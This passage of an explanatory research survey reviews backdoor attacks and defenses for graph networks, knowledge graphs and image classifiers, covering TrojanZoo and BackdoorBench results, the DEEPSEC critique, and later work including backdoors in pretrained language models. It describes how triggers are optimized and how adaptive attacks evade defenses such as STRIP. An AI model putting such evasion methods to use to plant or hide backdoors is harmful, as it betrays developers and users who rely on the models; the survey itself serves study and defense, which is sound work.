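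These later tests are strong evidence that a defender can find GTA's triggers in a poisoned citation network. They are weaker evidence about the original attack, because a developer who downloads a tampered GNN has no poisoned training graph to clean, although they could still screen the graphs that users submit. The tests also did not cover whole graphs, such as those in the molecule experiments, where GTA did best.

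### Defenses against many kinds of trigger

Defenses that look for dissimilar neighbors or outliers stop working once attackers learn to avoid creating them. RIGBD, the defense that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, instead tests how much a node's classification depends on a few of its edges. It trains a model on the suspect graph, deletes random edges and checks which predictions change. In a citation graph, an ordinary paper on databases has many citations that point to the same subject, so its prediction should be fairly stable. A poisoned node's prediction depends on the trigger, so it changes sharply when the edge to the trigger is deleted.

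By default, RIGBD deletes each edge with probability 0.5 and repeats this 20 times, so a trigger attached by a single edge is missing in about 10 rounds. RIGBD adds up the changes in each node's predictions and marks the nodes with the largest totals as suspects. It then trains a new model with the usual loss on the other nodes, while lowering the model's confidence in the target class on the suspects.

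The second step matters because the first can miss poisoned nodes. In one test against DPGBA, with few rounds and few deleted edges, RIGBD found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Removing just those nodes and training normally left the attack's success rate at around 80%, but RIGBD's training reduced it to 1.86%. On six datasets, GTA succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without a defense, and at most 0.34% of the time with RIGBD.

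Pan and Chen repeated many of these tests in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) and found GTA harder to stop on the two smaller datasets. The table gives GTA's success rate after each defense in the 2024 tests by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues and in the 2026 tests.

| Dataset | Outlier detection, 2024 | Outlier detection, 2026 | RIGBD, 2024 | RIGBD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.04% | 59.56% | 0.00% | 9.74% |
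| PubMed | 0.03% | 40.00% | 0.01% | 2.30% |
| Flickr | 2.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

Both groups used three-node triggers and the same number of poisoned nodes on these datasets. The gap in outlier detection may come from the number of nodes that the defender removes. On Cora, 40 triggers contain 120 nodes, but 3% of the training graph is only about 70 nodes, so a defender who removed 3% would miss some trigger nodes. On PubMed, 3% is just enough to cover all 480 trigger nodes if the detector makes almost no mistakes, and on the two larger graphs it is more than enough. This would fit the 2026 results if Pan and Chen kept the 3% cutoff from the original defense. The gap could also come from where the defender removes outliers. Removing them from both the training graph and the graph that the finished model classifies is much safer than removing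 them only from the training graph.

Pan and Chen's main criticism of RIGBD is that it fails against a different attack, SPEAR, which changes the features of existing nodes. SPEAR adds no edges, so deleting edges doesn't expose it, and it succeeded between 62% and almost 100% of the time with RIGBD in place. Their own defense, CoGBD, looks for nodes whose features don't fit their neighborhood. On OGB-arxiv, the average similarity between a node and its neighborhood was 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes and −0.10 for GTA's, so GTA is much more conspicuous than UGBA by this measure. CoGBD reduced GTA's success rate to below 1% on all four datasets and SPEAR's to at most 7.3%.

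These figures don't cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs a trigger to evade the defense. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*. They argue that a trigger needs a lot of influence to change a node's label, which can come from either a few powerful nodes or many weaker ones combined. Their defense, PRAETORIAN, checks for both. It hides each node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbors change, which exposes GTA. It also measures how well an autoencoder can reconstruct a node from its surroundings, which exposes DPGBA because trigger nodes that form a repeated pattern are easy to predict.

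PRAETORIAN reduced the attacks' average success rate to 0.55% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.62%. Adaptive attackers could reach 80% success only by adding so many trigger nodes that clean accuracy fell by more than 10%. If they kept accuracy close to normal, they succeeded at most 18.1% of the time. PRAETORIAN's advantage over other defenses is less certain, because Yang and colleagues give the average success rate under those defenses as above 20% in one place and at least 35% in another.

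GTA is therefore no longer a strong attack on node classification when the defender can inspect the training graph. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new attacks, as in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025).

### Knowledge graphs

Xi, Ji, Wang and other co-authors extended this line of work in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023). A knowledge graph stores facts as labeled edges between entities, such as a "treats" edge from a drug to a disease. A reasoning system represents the entities and a user's question as vectors, and answers with the entities whose vectors are closest to the question's. This lets it answer questions that require several facts, even if some are missing from the graph.

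The attack, called ROAR, makes the system give a chosen wrong answer to questions that contain a particular pattern, such as a certain combination of symptoms, while leaving answers to other questions almost unchanged. The pattern acts much like a trigger, but the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model's parameters directly. The attacker can add false facts to the sources from which the knowledge graph is built, add misleading details to the question, or do both and optimize them together. Optimizing them together applies the idea behind *A Tale of Evil Twins* to a system that stores much of its knowledge outside the neural network.

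## 2022: TrojanZoo, a common test of backdoor attacks and defenses

Researchers who propose a backdoor attack usually test it against a few defenses, using their own choice of trigger, dataset and network, which makes results hard to compare. The papers on TrojanNN and a later attack, Latent Backdoor, used triggers of different shapes, sizes and transparency on different data, so they don't show which attack is stronger. Pang, Zhang and colleagues built TrojanZoo to run attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Ji and Wang had already tried this for adversarial inputs, and the attempt drew heavy criticism.

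### DEEPSEC and Carlini's critique

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) collected many adversarial attacks and defenses on one platform and tested them on handwritten digits and CIFAR10. A user trains an ordinary model and stores adversarial inputs crafted against it, then trains a set of defended models and feeds them those inputs.

Nicholas Carlini of Google Research objected most to that last step. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that a real attacker would craft inputs against the defended model, so the stored inputs show only whether attacks on one model carry over to another. In a GitHub thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared this to storing a computer's bytes in an unusual order, which would make existing malware fail but leave the computer no more secure.

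Carlini also found faulty implementations. DEEPSEC's version of a simple one-step attack fooled a digit classifier 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version fooled it 66% of the time. The success rate of DEEPSEC's version had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points over 16 runs, so many of the differences between attacks in the paper could be noise. Ling and colleagues had also ranked defenses by their average performance over all attacks, although an attacker would pick the attack that works best.

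The owner of the DEEPSEC code replied that from the start the paper had covered only attackers who don't know about the defense, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one. In a second thread, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the owner admitted a mistake in the loss function for adversarial training and promised to fix it. But the owner defended using the same small network and short training for every defense, arguing that different networks might make the comparison unfair. Aleksander Madry, whose group had developed this form of adversarial training, largely agreed with Carlini and warned against drawing broad conclusions from a setting that could severely weaken one of the defenses.

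The reply about scope is reasonable, but the paper's conclusions called the defenses "more or less" effective without repeating the restriction. According to Carlini, a conference speaker had already quoted the paper to argue that defenses work against attackers with full access to the model.

### What the platform contains

TrojanZoo covers image classifiers. Its eight attacks include BadNets, TrojanNN and IMC. Latent Backdoor gives images with the trigger the same internal representation as images of the target class, so the backdoor survives when a developer adds a new classifier. Another attack hides the difference between these two kinds of image from a second network trained to detect it. Of the remaining three, one uses a reflection of another photograph as the trigger, one places the trigger at random positions, and one adds a small module to the network that recognizes the trigger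 and overrides the prediction.

The 14 defenses fall into four families.

| Family | What the defender does | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Input reformation | Alters every input to disrupt a possible trigger | Randomized smoothing, down-upsampling, manifold projection |
| Input filtering | Looks for inputs with a trigger | STRIP, NEO, activation clustering, spectral signatures |
| Model sanitization | Repairs the model without checking it first | Fine-pruning, adversarial retraining |
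| Model inspection | Looks for a backdoor in the model | Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, TABOR, NeuronInspect, ABS |

TrojanZoo evaluates attacks with six metrics, including the success rate, the drop in clean accuracy, the trade-off between success and clean accuracy, the model's confidence in its answers, and how much the neurons activated by the trigger differ from those activated by clean images. It evaluates defenses with ten metrics, including false alarms, running time and how closely a reconstructed trigger matches the real one.

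The existing platform most similar to TrojanZoo was TrojAI, a contest in which participants try to identify backdoored models. TrojAI offers over 10,000 such models and also covers language, but it tests only model inspection, and participants don't know which attack produced a model. Pang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to learn which attacks a defense handles well, and that nobody can use TrojAI to test adaptive attacks. Hiding the attacks also has an advantage, because participants can't tune their defenses to them.

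TrojanZoo addresses some of Carlini's objections. Pang and colleagues ran each defense on the backdoored models, reported every pair of attack and defense separately, and gave standard deviations for most defense results. They trained ten models per setting and tested each with 100 pairs of images, with and without the trigger. However, the attacks in the main comparison were still not adapted to the defenses, and they later adapted only one. TrojanZoo also reimplements other people's methods, and Carlini had warned that new implementations must be checked against the originals.

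### Attack results

In TrojanZoo's results, α is the trigger's transparency, so the trigger is opaque at α = 0 and contributes only 20% of a pixel's color at α = 0.8. The mixing formula printed in the paper reverses the weights, but the results only make sense if α is the transparency. "ImageNet" here means a subset with 10 classes, so a model that guesses at random would pick the target class 10% of the time.

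The table gives attack success rates without any defense. "Faint" means α = 0.8.

| Attack | CIFAR10, faint 3×3 trigger | Same, after full fine-tuning | ImageNet, opaque 3×3 trigger | ImageNet, faint 7×7 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 30.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 27.1% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| IMC | 100% | 88.7% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

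The four attacks perform similarly with opaque triggers, but IMC does better with faint ones, and on the larger ImageNet pictures it is the only one that still works. After fine-tuning, Latent Backdoor does better than IMC.

Pang and colleagues were ranking their own attack, IMC, and some of their other figures are less favorable to it. When each attack started from a clean model, IMC lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for BadNets and 0.4 for TrojanNN. Training the backdoored model from scratch reduced IMC's accuracy loss to 0.9 points without lowering its success rate.

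A more serious weakness appeared when the developer's data differed from the attacker's. Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in models trained on ImageNet and transferred the models to CIFAR10. BadNets still succeeded 77.0% of the time, but TrojanNN fell to 26.9%, IMC to 14.3% and Latent Backdoor to 10.0%, about the rate of random guessing. The researchers attribute this to optimized triggers overfitting the data used to optimize them. The weakness matters because the groups usually assume the developer's task differs from the original one. The fine-tuning results in the table come from the easier case, in which both tasks use the same dataset.

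One experiment isolates the effect of optimizing trigger and model together, the central idea of *A Tale of Evil Twins*, better than that paper did. Pang and colleagues built three versions of the BadNets attack: one with a fixed trigger, one with a trigger optimized before training, and one with trigger and model optimized together. With a very faint trigger (α = 0.9), joint optimization raised the success rate by more than 60 percentage points over the fixed trigger. Because all three are versions of the same attack, this is good evidence that joint optimization helps when the trigger is that faint.

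The size of the trigger mattered much less than its transparency. On CIFAR10, a single opaque pixel was often enough if the attacker accepted a drop of up to five points in clean accuracy. IMC succeeded 99.7% of the time, and the reflection attack 77.7%. But on ImageNet, where one pixel is about 1/50,000 of the picture, every attack failed with a single pixel at α = 0.3.

Scattering a trigger's nine pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square raised BadNets' success rate from 72.4% to 97.6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that free placement gives the attacker more room to optimize. But BadNets doesn't optimize its trigger, so this can't explain its gain, and the two attacks that optimize most thoroughly, IMC and Latent Backdoor, did slightly worse with scattered pixels.

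Details that papers often treat as minor also changed the results. BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time when every training batch contained images with the trigger, 59.3% when those images were shuffled into the whole dataset, and 21.6% when the attacker combined separate losses for images with and without the trigger. The last figure is partly due to a very low weight, 0.01, on the loss for images with the trigger. The spread among these three rates is still wider than the gap between BadNets and IMC in the main comparison. The paper also gives two success rates for the reflection attack, 52.1% and 79.2%, under what appear to be identical conditions.

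### Defense results

The defense tests mostly use CIFAR10 and opaque triggers. In that setting, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time. The next table shows how many percentage points each defense cut from the attack success rate. The last column gives the loss of clean accuracy across all the attacks.

| Defense | BadNets | TrojanNN | Latent Backdoor | IMC | Clean accuracy lost |
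|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Down-upsampling | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 to 4.9 |
| Manifold projection | 6.0 | 37.4 | 42.6 | 16.0 | 10.8 to 11.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 82.9 | 86.5 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 0.4 at most |
| Adversarial retraining | 83.2 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 10.4 to 11.4 |

Adversarial retraining was the only one of these defenses that worked against all eight attacks. It cut their success rates by 83 to 100 percentage points, leaving most at about the rate of random guessing. But it also lowered the model's accuracy from 95% to about 84%, which few developers would accept without a strong reason to suspect a backdoor. Fine-pruning barely reduced accuracy and worked well on the older attacks, but it did poorly against IMC and Latent Backdoor. Pang and colleagues attribute this to these attacks using all the neurons, not just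 a few that the defender can remove.

STRIP had the opposite pattern. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, it detected 99% of IMC's inputs and 91% of Latent Backdoor's, but only 13% of TrojanNN's and 7% of BadNets', the last barely above the false alarm rate. STRIP's inventors had reported that it missed fewer than 1% of inputs with a trigger. A nine-pixel trigger may be too weak to dominate a blend of two images unless the attacker has optimized it, but a difference between the implementations could also explain the discrepancy.

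STRIP had done worse against optimized backdoors in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, where the attacker adapted to the defense. Without this adaptation, joint optimization produced a stronger trigger, which made the backdoor easier for STRIP to detect.

Neural Cleanse detected BadNets and TrojanNN, with average anomaly indexes of 3.08 and 2.69 against a threshold of 2, but missed IMC at 1.66. ABS, which looks for single neurons that strongly favor one class, detected IMC with an index of 3.15. Pang and colleagues conclude that IMC evades most model inspection. It evaded four of the five methods, but two of those, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, scored every attack in the comparison below the threshold, including BadNets.

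Pang and colleagues call the defenses' running times marginal. STRIP took 0.18 seconds per image, but NEO took 7.7 seconds, which would be far too slow for a car reading traffic signs. Adversarial retraining took nearly five hours per model.

They then adapted IMC to one defense from each family: manifold projection, STRIP, adversarial retraining and ABS. Against STRIP, for example, the attacker trains the model to ignore very faint copies of the trigger, so the trigger stops working when STRIP blends it with another image. Adaptation weakened all four defenses, and larger triggers gave the attacker more freedom to adapt.

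### Why adversarial retraining failed in 2020 and worked in 2022

Both papers tested adversarial retraining against IMC, but the attacks were very different.

| | 2020 test | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the attack works on | One chosen image per model | Any image with the trigger |
| Change to the input | Up to 0.001 to 0.03 per pixel, depending on the dataset | A patch of 3×3 pixels |
| Example of the result | Close to 80% success after retraining (skin lesions) | About 10% success after retraining (CIFAR10) |

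During retraining, TrojanZoo limited the adversarial changes to 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03. An opaque patch changes its nine pixels by far more than that, while the changes in the 2020 test stayed within that limit. If only resistance to small changes mattered, retraining should have done better in 2020, so something else must explain the difference.

The adversarial inputs used for retraining may partly activate the backdoor, as Niu and colleagues' observation suggests, so training on them with correct labels would weaken the backdoor for every image. The models from 2020 had only memorized an exception for one test image, which retraining on other images could easily leave intact. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both attacks against the same retraining procedure.

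The results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general conclusion about adversarial retraining. It can remove a patch backdoor when the attacker hasn't prepared for it, but an attacker who expects it can use adversarial training while planting the backdoor, so that later retraining changes little.

### Heatmaps as a defense

TrojanZoo's abstract reports that "exploiting model interpretability significantly improves defense robustness." The supporting experiment used heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Pang and colleagues ran 100 images, with and without the trigger, through one clean and one backdoored model and measured how much the trigger changed the heatmaps for the target class. The difference was 0.12% in the clean model and 8.52% in the backdoored one.

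This shows that the trigger leaves a visible trace, but Pang and colleagues didn't build or test a defense that uses it. The comparison also requires the same image with and without the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. The platform includes a defense based on heatmaps, NeuronInspect, but it was one of the two that failed to flag any attack. In the body of the paper, Pang and colleagues conclude only that the approach "seems promising," and they note that an attacker might learn to manipulate the heatmaps. Ji and Wang had studied such manipulation in an earlier joint paper, *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*.

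### BackdoorBench

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe TrojanZoo as the benchmark most similar to their own, *BackdoorBench*. BackdoorBench is larger, with 20 attacks, 32 defenses and 11,492 combinations of attack, defense and setting, and they aimed to make its code simpler and easier for academics to extend. They kept BadNets and TrojanNN but left out IMC, so their results can't be used to check IMC's high ranking independently. One of their selection rules excludes methods whose many steps or settings make them hard to reproduce, but they don't say whether this is why IMC is missing.

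Wu and colleagues also measure whether a defended model gives an image with the trigger its correct label, and not just whether it avoids the target class. This proved harder on datasets with more classes. Another of their metrics combines the benefit and cost of a defense in one score:

(drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a rise in either number counts as a drop of zero. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. By this formula, adversarial retraining against IMC in TrojanZoo would score (0.897 − 0.114 + 1) / 2, or about 0.89, and fine-pruning about 0.63. The score makes comparison easy, but it treats a point of clean accuracy as worth no more than a point of attack success. A hospital that screens thousands of patients for skin cancer would probably not agree.

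Most defenses in BackdoorBench removed BadNets easily, as adversarial retraining and fine-pruning had in TrojanZoo. Surprisingly, most did poorly on all four datasets against Blended, an old attack that mixes a faint, unoptimized pattern into the whole image. TrojanZoo tested another version of the attack from the same 2017 paper, with randomly placed triggers, and it succeeded only 11.5% of the time when the trigger was faint. An attack's ranking in a benchmark can thus depend heavily on which version the researchers implement. TrojanZoo recommends testing defenses against increasingly optimized attacks, but the Blended result shows that a simple trigger covering the whole image can also be a hard test.

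Two other findings are reasons for caution about results from a single setting. TrojanZoo poisons 1% of the training data for BadNets by default, while Wu and colleagues varied the share from 0.1% to 10%. Against defenses that fine-tune the model on clean data, attack success often rose with the share of poisoned images and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. Most defenses also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. TrojanZoo's defense results come mainly from CIFAR10, so they may overstate how well the defenses work on larger tasks.

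### Later joint papers beyond the platform

Pang and colleagues named language models and poisoned training data among the areas that TrojanZoo left out, and the two groups later worked on both. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Xi, Du and colleagues found that hiding random words changes a language model's representation of a text more if the text contains a trigger, which gives the defender a way to detect it. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023), Li, Pang and colleagues attacked models that learn from unlabeled images. Their attack, CTRL, reached success rates of up to 99% with at most 1% of the images poisoned, and BackdoorBench now includes it. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), largely the same researchers found that the backdoor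 and the ordinary task are more entangled in self-supervised models than in models trained on labels, so defenses that try to separate the two often fail. *The Dark Side of AutoML* (2023), by Pang, Li and colleagues, showed that an attacker can use software that searches for good network designs to find one whose structure makes it vulnerable to certain triggers. The weakness remains even if the developer trains the network from scratch on clean data.
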